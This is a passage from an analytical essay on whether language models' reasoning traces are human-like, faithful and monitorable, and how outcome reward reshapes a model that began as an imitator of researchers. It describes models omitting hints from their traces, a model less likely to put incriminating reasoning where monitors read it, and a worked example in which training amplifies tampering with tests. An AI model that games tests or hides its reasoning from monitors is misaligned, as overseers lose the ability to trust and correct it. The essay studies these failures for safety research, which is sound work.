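The drop after distillation is more surprising. The students matched R1's distribution of trace lengths but did not learn which problems drew its longest traces. If anything, they resembled R1 slightly less in this respect than before distillation. Hu and colleagues conclude that human-like effort comes from reinforcement, not imitation. That seems too strong, because R1 had itself imitated about 800,000 examples before its last round of reinforcement learning.

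They offer two explanations for the drop. The first is that the students inflate their old answers by a constant factor, since the students used about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer as before. But the researchers took logarithms of the lengths, so lengthening every trace by the same factor would add a constant to each logarithm and leave the correlation unchanged. Something must also have changed which problems got the longer traces. The second explanation, which is more promising, is that imitation gives filler the same weight as the step that solved the problem, whereas reward keeps a long trace only if it led to the right answer.

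The plan to record researchers also relies on imitation, so this result may apply to it too. A model trained on notebooks might learn how long entries usually are without learning which problems need a long one. But the student models here copied another model, and nobody has run the same test on a model that copied people.

People also give up, which makes response time harder to use as a measure of effort. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) separates recognizing that a problem is difficult from deciding how much thought to give it, and the title describes how people and models differ. A research assistant that never gives up could be useful, but people would be wrong to take its persistence as a sign that an idea is promising.

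### How the work is organised

In the 1980s the mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld developed his theory of problem solving from process records, analysing hundreds of hours of videotape of students and mathematicians thinking aloud. He divided their work into episodes such as reading the problem, analysing it, exploring, carrying out a plan and checking. He later added monitoring, in which solvers assess their progress.

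*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) applied these categories to 15 models' work on 100 olympiad-level problems. People labelled 7,067 sentences. GPT-5, which agreed with those labels 86% of the time, then labelled the full set of 410,991. The table shows how much of some models' text fell into each of the larger categories.

| Model | Analysing | Carrying out | Exploring | Checking | Average tokens |
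|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31% | 36% | 9% | 10% | 9,250 |
| 1.5-billion-parameter student of R1 | 27% | 34% | 13% | 11% | 9,897 |
| The same student after training to control its length | 18% | 34% | 15% | 7% | 2,437 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, without long reasoning | 23% | 46% | 1% | 3% | 700 |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 41% | 3% | 5% | 690 |

Reasoning models explore and check much more than ordinary models do. They usually begin with analysis, carry out most of the work in the middle of the trace and check more toward the end. They also move back and forth between exploring and assessing their progress, which ordinary models seldom do. In a sample of 500 traces, correct answers were more common when exploration led to an assessment of progress or to new analysis, and less common when exploration took up a large share of the trace.

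The small student organises its work much as R1 does, but Hu and colleagues found that R1's students, including this one, matched R1's effort poorly. Imitation can apparently preserve the organisation of reasoning without preserving the effort, though the two studies used very different problems.

Further training can also stop the traces from being organised like human reasoning. The third row of the table shows the student after a form of reinforcement learning meant to control the length of its traces. The student wrote 75% less text overall but 85% less checking. Another method of shortening the traces kept the balance between checking and other text much closer to the original, so the disproportionate loss of checking isn't inevitable. However, a developer who looked only at length and accuracy would not notice this loss.

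Schoenfeld's categories describe the traces well, but the study had no human solvers, so we don't know whether a person would have spent a tenth of the time checking. The reasoning mode of Qwen3-32B devoted 56% of its text to checking on 50 grade-school problems, compared with 11% on the olympiad problems. A competent adult seems very unlikely to do the same.

Checking and doubt make a trace look careful. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) examined whether the behaviours that reasoning models show more often go with correct answers. They studied 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, some of which also handle images. They had GPT-4o label nine behaviours in 15,282 traces, then, for each behaviour, subtracted the accuracy of traces without it from that of traces with it.

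Across the benchmarks, reasoning models corrected themselves in 21 to 55% of traces, compared with 3 to 15% for ordinary models. They also tested hypotheses and expressed uncertainty much more often. But in the text-only models, traces that expressed uncertainty were 14 percentage points less likely to be correct, and testing hypotheses made a difference of only one point. Confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning was one of the best signs of a correct answer. Traces with such confidence were right 99.6% of the time, compared with 20% for traces without it, but reasoning models showed it no more often than ordinary models.

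The last result is probably inflated, because GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it labelled the traces, and confidence looks better justified to a judge who knows that the answer is right. The negative figure for uncertainty may partly reflect difficulty, since models may express more doubt on harder questions. To control for this, Nyandwi and colleagues had the small model Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 mathematics problems eight times and compared traces of the same problem. In the model's reasoning version, expressing uncertainty made almost no difference to accuracy, while traces with self-correction were 27 points more accurate. In the ordinary version, traces with self-correction were only 8 points more accurate. Self-correction therefore seems to help reasoning models reach correct answers, but the doubt they express may have little to do with whether the answer is right.

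This study has no human solvers either, so it can't show whether expressed doubt is a better guide in people. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to an answer because its researchers recruited people online to think aloud while solving 30 problems that needed no special expertise. Ten were story problems with clear answers, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten were open-ended cases. The researchers compared 1,346 human transcripts with 450 traces, one per problem from each of 15 open models. GPT-4.1 scored every transcript and trace for 28 elements of reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts or working backward from a goal, on a scale from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present).

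The models' traces contained every reasoning element that people used, and after adjusting for length, 25 of the 28 elements were more common in the traces than in people's reasoning. People showed more awareness of the situation and of their own limits. The elements associated with correct answers were much the same in both groups. A list of the kinds of steps people take would therefore do little to distinguish their reasoning from the models'.

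The differences between humans and models were clearer when their answers were wrong. Incorrect human transcripts were much less coherent than correct ones, scoring 0.79 lower on average, while the gap for models was only 0.18. People who answered incorrectly also talked more about their own limits, for example by saying they were bad at this sort of problem. Models checked individual steps much less when they were wrong than when they were right, but their traces were still coherent.

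On open-ended problems, people paid slightly more attention to their goals and their own limits than they did on the story problems, and checked about as much. The models did less of all three. Li and colleagues think the models learned to check by training on problems with verifiable answers, and so check less when there is nothing to recompute. If they are right, the models are less careful on fuzzy tasks, where alignment researchers most need them to be careful.

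The evidence has some important weaknesses, however. Six of the 15 models are students of R1, and the researchers left R1 itself out of this comparison. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that such students may be poor stand-ins for a model that learned by reinforcement. The human participants weren't experts, and the average scores imply that they got only about 38% of the problems right, compared with about 79% for the models. For problems without a definite answer, GPT-4.1 judged responses against one from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so "correct" may partly have meant "similar to what a model would say". People who think aloud also leave out steps they have practised many times, which would make their reasoning look sparser than it was. A comparison between skilled researchers and a current frontier model might give quite different results.

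### How the traces read

In one problem from the think-aloud study, a close friend takes a day or two to answer texts but is attentive in person, and the solver has to work out what is happening and what to do about it. One participant, in 285 words, says the delay hurts because prompt replies matter to them. Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, uses 744 words and begins by breaking down the situation "the user described". Both conclude that the two friends have different communication styles. The model's English is ordinary, but its response reads like an adviser writing about someone else's problem.

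Some traces are much stranger, such as R1-Zero's, which sometimes mixed English with Chinese. De Varda told MIT News that reasoning models' traces often contain errors or "nonsensical bits" even when the final answer is right. He suspects that the models do the real computation in some form other than language, as he believes people do.

Reasoning traces from the frontier models of 2026 often look odd because they are extremely brief. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared traces from GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 on problems in mathematics, science and programming. Astra's traces were the shortest and least repetitive. They skip elementary steps and use facts without stating them. In one example, Astra writes a single clipped line of algebra, ending with the result, where Opus takes several lines. OpenAI has likewise reported that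 Astra has less tendency, and less need, to put its reasoning into words.

Astra's traces contain broadly the same kinds of step as the other models' traces, including analysis, planning and checking, but are more direct, with fewer false starts. Luo and colleagues treat the traces they studied as a stand-in for the models' hidden reasoning, which may differ from the traces in places. Their study had no human comparison group.

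It isn't clear that Astra reasons less like a person than R1 does. Astra's traces skip easy steps, drop verbs and use facts without stating them, but so do experts' notes to themselves. Luo and colleagues compare Astra's omissions to mental arithmetic, where a practised person doesn't write down every intermediate sum. A page of a mathematician's rough work may look more like Astra's traces than like R1's more explicit ones, and may be just as hard for anyone else to follow. Traces can therefore become more like human notes without becoming more legible. This matters for process records too, because a notebook that is useful to its author may be nearly useless to a reviewer.

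### From resemblance to trust

Under Premise 3, the steps should be human-like so that reviewers can check the work and the model handles unfamiliar cases as a person would. The evidence on effort helps with neither. A reviewer can't find an error by knowing that a problem took a long time, and two solvers can find the same problems hard for different reasons, so similar effort doesn't show that they would handle a new case the same way. At most, a reviewer might use unusually long traces to decide where to look first, but that requires knowing what length is usual for the model, not for people.

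Human wording does not help much either, and it can mislead. A reviewer needs a legible trace, which could be a formal proof that doesn't sound human. Phrases such as "but wait" are easy to add or remove. When Du and colleagues deleted them from the traces that a student model imitated, the student learned about as much as before. Nyandwi and colleagues' results suggest that admitting doubt, a very human-sounding habit, is a poor indicator of whether a reasoning model is right. Odd wording counts against a trace to the extent that it stops a competent reader from following it.

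Organisation is more relevant, since a reviewer who finds a check in the trace can repeat it. But the categories in these studies are too coarse to support the premise on their own. Suppose two models have just seen the probe in the notebook score 98%. One reruns the evaluation, gets 98% again and moves on. The other looks through the mistakes to find out why the score is so high. Both would get credit for checking, and it might take up a tenth of the text in each trace, but only the second model has done what the careful researcher did. The resemblance depends on when a model checks and what possible error it checks for.

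The think-aloud study offers the most relevant evidence on that question, and it is unfavourable. If stronger models trained by reinforcement also check their work less on open-ended problems and stay coherent while they fail, reviewers won't see the signs of trouble they are used to seeing in people. Models that resembled people in every other respect would then be harder to supervise than people, because the resemblance would encourage reviewers to rely on signs the models don't give.

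A better test, which none of the studies above ran, would look at individual decisions. Researchers could adapt the experiment that Bowkis and colleagues propose, in which an agent takes over a real project partway through. They could stop the project at a point where the next step is not obvious, ask several experienced researchers what they would do and why, and see how often a model makes the same choice for the same reason. The projects would have to include problems unlike those in the model's training.

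Even a good result would support premise 3 only if the written reasons determined what the model did. It would also apply only to the model tested, because outcome reward does not preserve the resemblance to human reasoning as developers train the model further. Training a model to imitate process records targets that resemblance directly, but models trained on R1's outputs show that a model can learn to predict its teacher's text without learning when to think hard.

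## Whether written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

A reasoning trace can contain every step a careful researcher would take and still have little to do with how the model got its answer. The same is true of a researcher's notebook. Three properties of such texts are easy to confuse. A text is legible if a competent reader can follow it, faithful if it gives the real reasons for the answer, and valid if its steps really lead from the question to the answer.

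Suppose a worksheet asks for 17 × 24, and somebody has pencilled the right answer, 408, at the foot of the page. A solver, who could be a person or a model, copies the number without doing any multiplication. Each of these texts would then have exactly one of the three properties:

| What the solver writes | Legible | Valid | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "17 × 20 is 350 and 17 × 4 is 58, which makes 408." | Yes | No | No |
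| A formal proof of 5,000 lines, which a proof-checking program accepts but no person can follow | No | Yes | No |
| "zq 408", where "zq" is the solver's private sign for copying a note | No | No | Yes |

A reader can test whether reasoning is legible by reading it, and whether it is valid by checking the steps against the question. The text doesn't show whether the reasoning is faithful, so testing that requires changing a possible cause of the answer, such as the pencilled number, and seeing whether the answer changes.

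Reviewers don't always need all three. If a proof is valid, it doesn't matter how its author thought of it. Faithfulness matters when reviewers can't check the result, as on fuzzy research tasks, or when they want to predict what the author will do next. The solver in the example will fail on any page where the pencilled note is wrong, but a reader of the first text would expect only multiplication errors.

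### What a reward on the answer does to the steps

In the common form of outcome reinforcement learning, a trace's weight is its score minus the average score for that question. Let s(t) be the chance that the answer is correct when the model has written trace t, and let s̄ be the average of that chance over all the traces the model might write. On average, the trace then gets the weight

s(t) − s̄

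so what the trace says affects its weight only by making the right answer more or less likely. Suppose half of a model's traces are sound and lead to the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half are vague and lead to it 30% of the time. The average is 60%, so the sound traces get +0.3 and the vague ones −0.3, and training favours the sound ones. But if the model is right 90% of the time whatever it writes, every trace gets an average weight of zero. Nothing in the reward then prefers sound steps to vague ones.

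In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and safety institutes, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) compare the steps of a trace to the activity inside the network, since training adjusts both only through their contribution to a rewarded answer. They see an advantage in this because an outcome reward puts no direct pressure on the trace to look helpful and harmless, whereas an ordinary chat model's written reasoning is under the same pressure to do so as the rest of its output. A trace may therefore openly contain a plan that the final answer conceals.

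Training on process records does put direct pressure on the steps, but a model can satisfy it by learning only how careful people sound.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured what outcome reward does to the steps in practice. They used two measures:

- **Causal importance.** Cut the trace off after each token in turn, make the model answer at once, and compare the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full trace. The score is the average difference, expressed as a divergence related to KL. It is zero if the model had settled on its answer before writing anything. A trace that leaves the model 10% sure of its answer for the first half and 95% sure for the second would score about 0.2 in nats.
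- **Sufficiency.** Remove the answer from the trace and give the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without. The trace passes if the second model gives the same answer both times. This is a lenient test, since a trace can pass with some steps missing.

They used outcome reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small chat model that had not previously been trained to write long traces, on 40 kinds of automatically marked puzzle. Accuracy generally improved, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 and sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. On geometry problems, the traces came to include specific calculations, which the model used. On problems about rearranging a grid of numbers, the traces shrank to a vague plan even as the answers improved.

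The simple calculation above suggests why, and a further experiment supports it. Yu and colleagues trained other copies of the model to answer without writing any reasoning. On the tasks where both measures had ended up low, these copies did about as well as the ones that reasoned, or slightly better. On the remaining tasks, the copies that reasoned scored about 18 points higher, so the reward had mostly left the steps empty where the model didn't need them.

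Two remedies worked. For the first, the researchers took eight tasks with very low scores and had the model imitate some traces by OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini before reinforcement learning began. Here is roughly where the two measures ended up:

| Traces imitated first | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
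| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. So a small number of good demonstrations can make a model depend on its written steps. But another model, o3-mini, wrote these demonstrations after the researchers asked it to explain each solution as if to a student. They weren't records of live thinking, and MIRI's rules excluded explanations of this kind.

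The second remedy, which needed no demonstrations, was to add one of the two measures to the reward. This improved that measure and usually the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model rewarded for sufficiency might repeat the question in its trace, so the researchers also scored the traces with the repetition removed, and the improvement remained.

These are small models solving puzzles, and causal importance is only one part of faithfulness. A high score means that the model's answer depends on the text, but the words might still affect the answer in ways that don't match what a reader takes them to mean.

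### Invalid traces from models that only imitated

A reasoning trace can go wrong even without reinforcement learning. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models purely by imitation on computer-generated school mathematics, where a program can check every step. In one problem, a salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee also has 21 salivary glands. A trace that adds the number of manatees where it needs the number of glands per manatee will get the right total through an invalid step.

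The training problems needed at most 15 operations, and every training trace was valid and had no unnecessary steps. On new problems with 15 operations, the main model was right 98.8% of the time, and only 0.5% of its correct answers had an invalid trace. That share rose to 7.5% with 20 operations and 31.6% with 23. In just over half of the invalid traces at 23 operations, the sentences made sense and the arithmetic was right, so a reader could find an error only by going back to the problem.

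This model had seen only good examples and had never been rewarded for hiding anything, yet its traces became unreliable as the problems became harder than the examples. Research is supposed to go beyond existing examples, so this is discouraging for anyone who plans to rely on imitated steps. However, the result is about validity. A trace containing a wrong number is still faithful if the model used that number in its calculation, as it may have done here. Puduppully and colleagues say they did not measure faithfulness, and they warn against extrapolating directly from such small models to frontier ones.

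They also deliberately damaged the training traces. In one version they scrambled the words in the opening sentences, about a fifth of the text. The resulting model also wrote scrambled openings, so none of its traces passed the check, but it got 60% of the hardest problems right, compared with 58% for the model trained on undamaged traces. With about 29% of the text scrambled, accuracy on 15-operation problems was 75%, compared with 25% for a model that wrote no trace. Some of this help must have come from the later sentences, which were still in order, but a model can evidently make good use of text that a reader can't follow.

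Another version paired each problem with a trace from a different problem. The model trained this way wrote steps about the wrong animals but still answered 82% of problems within the training range correctly. The model without traces scored 88%, so the traces weren't helping to produce the answers.

In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch to imitate something close to an ideal process record. They solved 500,000 mazes with a standard search algorithm and logged every operation as it happened. The trained model found a correct path through 80% of new mazes of the same kind, but through only five of 100 grids with no walls. On some of the easiest grids, it kept writing search steps until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

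The model had learned what the search looked like on familiar mazes, but not how to search. A large base model has much more general knowledge and would presumably do better. But this model did not learn the demonstrator's process even from a complete and faithful record of it, and no researcher's notebook will be as complete as those logs.

### Hints that the trace leaves out

In the usual test of faithfulness, an experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different answer. When the model switches to the hinted answer, the experimenter checks the trace for any mention of the hint.

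Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied this test to 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using six kinds of hint from a 2025 Anthropic study. The share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or to somebody's opinion (53.9%). A rougher keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a reviewer who reads only the final answers would miss many of them.

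*Unspoken Hints* (2025) reports that models often don't mention using a hint that gives only the answer, but are more likely to mention a hint written as an equation, perhaps because they have to work through it.

These percentages depend partly on how the cases were scored. Young notes that three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The 12 models also differ in size, design and training data, and several were trained with both imitation and reinforcement, so the comparison can't show which of the two makes traces more faithful.

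Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace that fails the test by omitting the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short explanation has to leave something out. They ran the test on three small chat models without special training in long reasoning, and at least 80% of the traces failed. But when they replaced failed traces with three dots, the model's answer changed in more than a fifth of cases in many settings. In those cases, the trace had contributed to the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

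Zaman and Srivastava also had the models write many traces for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned it in at least one of 16 traces nearly 90% of the time. They take this as a sign that the traces are incomplete. This is not very reassuring for a reviewer, who normally reads one trace, because if each trace has only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is still 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. For hints hidden in formatting or in data about the question, extra traces hardly helped.

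Their distinction is fair, and it applies to people too, since no notebook lists every influence on its author. But an omission that is harmless in an explanation can be serious in a safety check. If a model chose an experiment because a grader's note favoured it, a reviewer needs to know that, even if the rest of the trace is accurate. It is also hard to blame the problem on reinforcement learning for reasoning, given the high failure rate of ordinary chat models. Zaman and Srivastava cite earlier work in which reasoning models did better on the same test.

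### Monitoring without complete faithfulness

A trace can be useful for safety even if it is an incomplete account of the model's reasoning. To catch a model sabotaging an experiment, a monitor needs only some sign of the sabotage in the trace. Researchers call this property *monitorability*. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes tracking two aspects of it, legibility and coverage. Coverage is roughly how much of the necessary reasoning the trace contains.

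Korbak and colleagues give two reasons a harmful plan might show up in a trace. The model might need to write the plan down, or it might merely tend to. They are more confident in the first reason. In a standard language model, information passes through a fixed number of layers for each token, and only the written text carries results from the last layers back to the first. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that traces matter most on tasks the model can't do without them.

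Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the argument has limits. The text might carry the information in a form that people misread. Some harmful actions need little reasoning, and more capable models can do more reasoning without writing it down. A model that tends to think out loud but doesn't need to might also stop if it learned that someone was reading its traces.

Korbak and colleagues also warn that training could gradually make traces harder to monitor. Earlier training methods relied almost entirely on text that people had written or judged, while reasoning models get more of their training from outcome rewards, which don't favour readable English. This favours using human records, at least to keep traces readable. But they warn in the same paper that training the steps directly, for instance to follow a certain style, can make them less faithful. Training a model to imitate careful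 researchers would carry that risk, because it would train the steps directly and teach a style.

The most recent evidence from a leading model is unfavourable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning trace. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. OpenAI considers Astra the better aligned of the two and found no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, but it still concludes that developers need ways of auditing a model that don't depend on reading its traces.

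The model's architecture may also be part of the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between written tokens. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. A model built this way could learn entirely from human notebooks and still do much of its reasoning without writing it down.

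### What people can report about their own thinking

A process record relies on people reporting their own thinking, and psychologists have long disagreed about how accurately they can do this. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon set out the best-known defence of thinking aloud in *Protocol Analysis*. They held that people can report what they are attending to at the moment, as long as they say it without explaining or justifying it. Doing so takes extra thinking and can change how they solve the problem. Well-practised steps go unreported because people no longer attend to them. Reports made long afterwards are less reliable because people fill the gaps with what seems likely.

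By this standard, a recording of researchers talking to themselves about a failed experiment is good evidence, and better than a notebook tidied up that evening. MIRI's annotated games fall in between, because the writers had to record the thoughts as they went along but wrote them for an outsider to understand.

People can also be influenced by things they don't attend to. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

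Nisbett and Wilson also discuss an older experiment in which people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. One solution is to set a cord swinging. When people were stuck, the experimenter casually brushed against a cord and made it move. Many then found the solution within a minute, but most didn't mention the moving cord when they explained how they had thought of it. This experiment is very close to the hint test for models.

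Defenders of thinking aloud can reply that the researchers in both experiments asked for causes afterwards, which Ericsson and Simon advise against. A recording made during the attempt might have captured someone remarking on the moving cord. Recording the shoppers as they chose would probably not have revealed the effect of the stockings' position, since they seem to have been unaware of it.

For *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025), Wurgaft, Prystawski and colleagues collected what they believe is the largest set of think-aloud recordings so far. Their 640 participants thought aloud while playing the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. Another 60 people played without being asked to think aloud.

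Every 20 seconds, software prompted anyone who had said too little, but 1,240 of the 6,400 recordings still contained nothing relevant to the game. After further exclusions, 4,947 recordings remained.

The people who thought aloud solved 49% of the problems and took 125 seconds per problem, compared with 53% and 118 seconds for those who did not. The difference in success rate narrowly missed statistical significance. But the same problems were difficult for both groups, and Wurgaft and colleagues cite a review of 94 earlier studies that found no evidence that thinking aloud changes what people do. Thinking aloud seems to slow people down a little without changing how they solve problems.

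These comparisons can't show whether the recordings are complete. For example, 47% of the people who failed problems that require division never tried dividing, according to their transcripts. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that not considering division was a major cause of failure. That is plausible, but some people may have considered it without saying so. The researchers acknowledge that verbal reports may omit some of what people think.

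Claude 3.5 Sonnet converted transcripts of the recordings into diagrams of each person's search in under two hours, at a cost of $74. At the human coders' pace, the same work would have taken 816 hours. The model's diagrams agreed with the coders' diagrams somewhat less than the coders' diagrams agreed with each other.

### Whether predicted thoughts have to matter

Even if human records were perfectly faithful, the thoughts written by a model trained on them might not show how it reached its answer. In a comment on MIRI's announcement of the Visible Thoughts Project, a reader objected that a model could predict the author's thoughts and the story by unrelated mechanisms. The predicted thoughts would then give no information about how the model produced the story. Another reader worried that people would mistake the predicted thoughts for a description of what was happening inside the model.

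A third reader replied that a thought written after the story is a rationalisation, but if the model writes the thought first, it has the thought in front of it when it produces the story. MIRI's plan put the thoughts first, so they could influence the story, but they might not. For example, a model trained on notebooks might see a probe score 98% and write "far too good, so something was leaking", and then "I read through its mistakes". It may have predicted the second sentence directly from the score, because notebooks often describe a look at the errors after a surprising result. If so, it would have read through the mistakes even without the suspicion.

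If people's written thoughts help predict what they do next, a model trained to imitate them will have a lower loss if it uses its thoughts. The less the thoughts help with prediction, the weaker this incentive is. For example, nothing in the dungeon master's thoughts could have helped a model predict MIRI's centaur, so the model would have to choose the creature in some other way.

One of the two people who wrote MIRI's sample game explained in the discussion that they took turns, so that the person who wrote each passage had never written the thought behind it. This was a useful safeguard, because the next writer noticed at once whenever a thought left too much open. It works much like Yu and colleagues' sufficiency test, with a person in place of the second model.

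Outcome reward gives a model a different reason to use its thoughts, because it sometimes can't get the right answer without them. Neither method guarantees that the model uses its written thoughts to reach the answer, so supporters of either have to test for this in the finished model, as MIRI planned to do by editing thoughts. For a research assistant, someone could delete the sentence about the leak, or replace it with "98%, as expected", and see whether the model still reads through the mistakes. If it does, the sentence was not why the model read them, whether it learned to write that sentence from a notebook or from rewards.

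Supporters of human records therefore can't assume that faithful records will produce a faithful imitator. Their critics can fairly add that the records leave out causes, and that models trained only by imitation also wrote invalid steps. But these flaws don't make reasoning traces learned by reinforcement trustworthy, especially on tasks the model finds easy, where the reward hardly constrains the steps.

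Records of people may still have an advantage, because when someone's notes omit the real reason for a decision, other people can often guess it from what they know about human behaviour. A colleague who saw the cord move could explain the sudden solution even though the solver couldn't. Reviewers have much less basis for guessing when a reward has shaped the unwritten part of the reasoning. An imitator would share the advantage only if its unwritten reasoning also resembled a person's, and the maze experiment shows that it may not, even when the written part looks right.

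## What outcome reward does to a model that began as an imitator

Suppose a developer has trained a model to imitate careful researchers. The model imitates them well but solves few hard problems, so the developer starts rewarding it for results. Premise 2 of the safety argument was that the model's behaviour stays close to the researchers' in the situations where people use it. Whether that still holds depends on how far the reward changes the model's behaviour, and in which direction, since the reward is meant to change it.

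Developers often penalise the model's KL divergence from the starting model to keep the two close. This is the most favourable case for premise 2, and it has an exact solution.

### The optimum under a penalty

Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model responds to a task with trace y, including any actions it takes along the way. Let π(y) be the same probability for the trained model, and r(y) the reward for that trace. The developer chooses a positive number β, the strength of the penalty, and training tries to maximise

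J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π₀)

The best possible π follows in four steps:

1. Write out the divergence, which gives J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))].
2. Move the reward inside the logarithm, which gives J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))].
3. The expression π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) is not a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to 1. Call their sum Z, and let π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Then J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).
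4. The term β log Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the optimum.

In short, π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) derives the same result for language models. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves it for the whole sequence of states an agent passes through, so the result applies to a week of research as well as a single answer.

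When the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the optimum multiplies the probability of every passing trace by the same factor, exp(1/β), leaves the failing traces unchanged, and then rescales the total to 1. If one passing trace was three times as likely as another before training, it still is afterwards. As β shrinks towards 0, the failing traces disappear, leaving the starting model's distribution conditioned on passing. The developer could get the same behaviour without any training by sampling from the starting model until a trace passes.

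### When tampering passes the test

Suppose the task is to write a program that passes a set of tests. In 1 attempt in 1,000, the starting model tampers with the tests, and tampering always passes. On an easier task, 2 attempts in 100 pass honestly. On a harder one, only 1 in 10,000 does. The formula gives these rates for the trained model:

| Penalty strength β | Easier task, honest passes | Easier task, tampering | Harder task, honest passes | Harder task, tampering |
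|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 5.2% | 0.26% | 0.03% | 0.27% |
| 0.2 | 72% | 3.6% | 1.3% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 4.8% | 8.7% | 87% |
| Close to 0 | 95% | 4.8% | 9% | 91% |

Tampering makes up about 5% of passes on the easier task, about 91% on the harder one, and all of them on a task nobody can do honestly. A stronger penalty doesn't change these shares, because it reduces tampering and honest success in the same proportion. Whatever the value of β, the harder task produces about ten times as much tampering as honest work.

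If the starting model passes with probability s, conditioning on a pass can multiply the probability of any behaviour by at most 1/s, which is about 48 for the easier task and 909 for the harder one. The trained model's divergence from the starting model is log(1/s), or 3.9 and 6.8 nats. Both are too large for the imitation bound to limit anything. The guarantee is therefore weakest on the tasks where the imitator most needs improvement, which include much of the alignment research that people hope to hand over.

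### Selecting from what the imitator might have done

Korbak, Perez and Buckley view this kind of training as Bayesian inference. The starting model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and π* is the updated belief. They point out that without a penalty, the best model puts all its probability on whichever text scores highest, even if the reward is perfect. A penalty preserves the variety of the original model. In one of their examples, a developer wants a dialogue system that never swears. The ideal result gives zero probability to replies that contain swearing and leaves the relative probabilities of all other replies unchanged.

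One reply to the tampering example is that conditioning only selects among things the imitator might have done, so a careful enough imitator will succeed in the ways a careful person would. If the starting model tampers once in 10 million attempts instead of once in 1,000, tampering makes up only 0.1% of the passes on the harder task. Starting from a very good imitator therefore has a real benefit, although a developer would need to see about 30 million attempts without tampering to be reasonably sure of such a low rate.

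But "might have done" covers almost any text, because a language model gives some probability to nearly everything. That includes a line of attack with so many steps that nobody would ever see the imitator complete it. Training can still reach it gradually if it rewards partial progress.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways such training can go wrong. The developer may choose the wrong target distribution, or training may fail to reach the target. Tampering is the first kind of failure, because π* itself contains it, so a better training method would only bring the model closer to a bad target. They also concede that their theory doesn't explain some regularities of real training, such as why reward tends to rise roughly in line with the square root of the divergence.

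Real training also departs from the formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which examines how to use text-predicting models safely, observes that explicit penalties often give much the same result as stopping training once the divergence reaches some limit. The penalties raise the measured reward at a given divergence, but not the true reward, the quality that the measure was supposed to capture. Some developers leave the penalty out, and the model that Goel and colleagues trained to write research plans scored better without one. Without a penalty, all mixtures of passing traces earn the same reward, so the outcome depends on what the model finds first. In a batch of 16 attempts at the harder task, the chance of at least one case of tampering is about 1.6%, while the chance of at least one honest pass is about 0.16%. The model will therefore probably be rewarded for tampering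 first, and will then tamper more often in later batches.

Repeated training can also undo a penalty. Suppose the developer trains in rounds and measures each round's divergence from the model the previous round produced. After k rounds, the optimum is proportional to π₀(y) exp(k r(y)/β), the same as after one round with a penalty k times weaker. Ten rounds at β = 1 are therefore equivalent to one round at β = 0.1, and tampering on the harder task rises to 87%, compared with 0.27% after a single round at β = 1.

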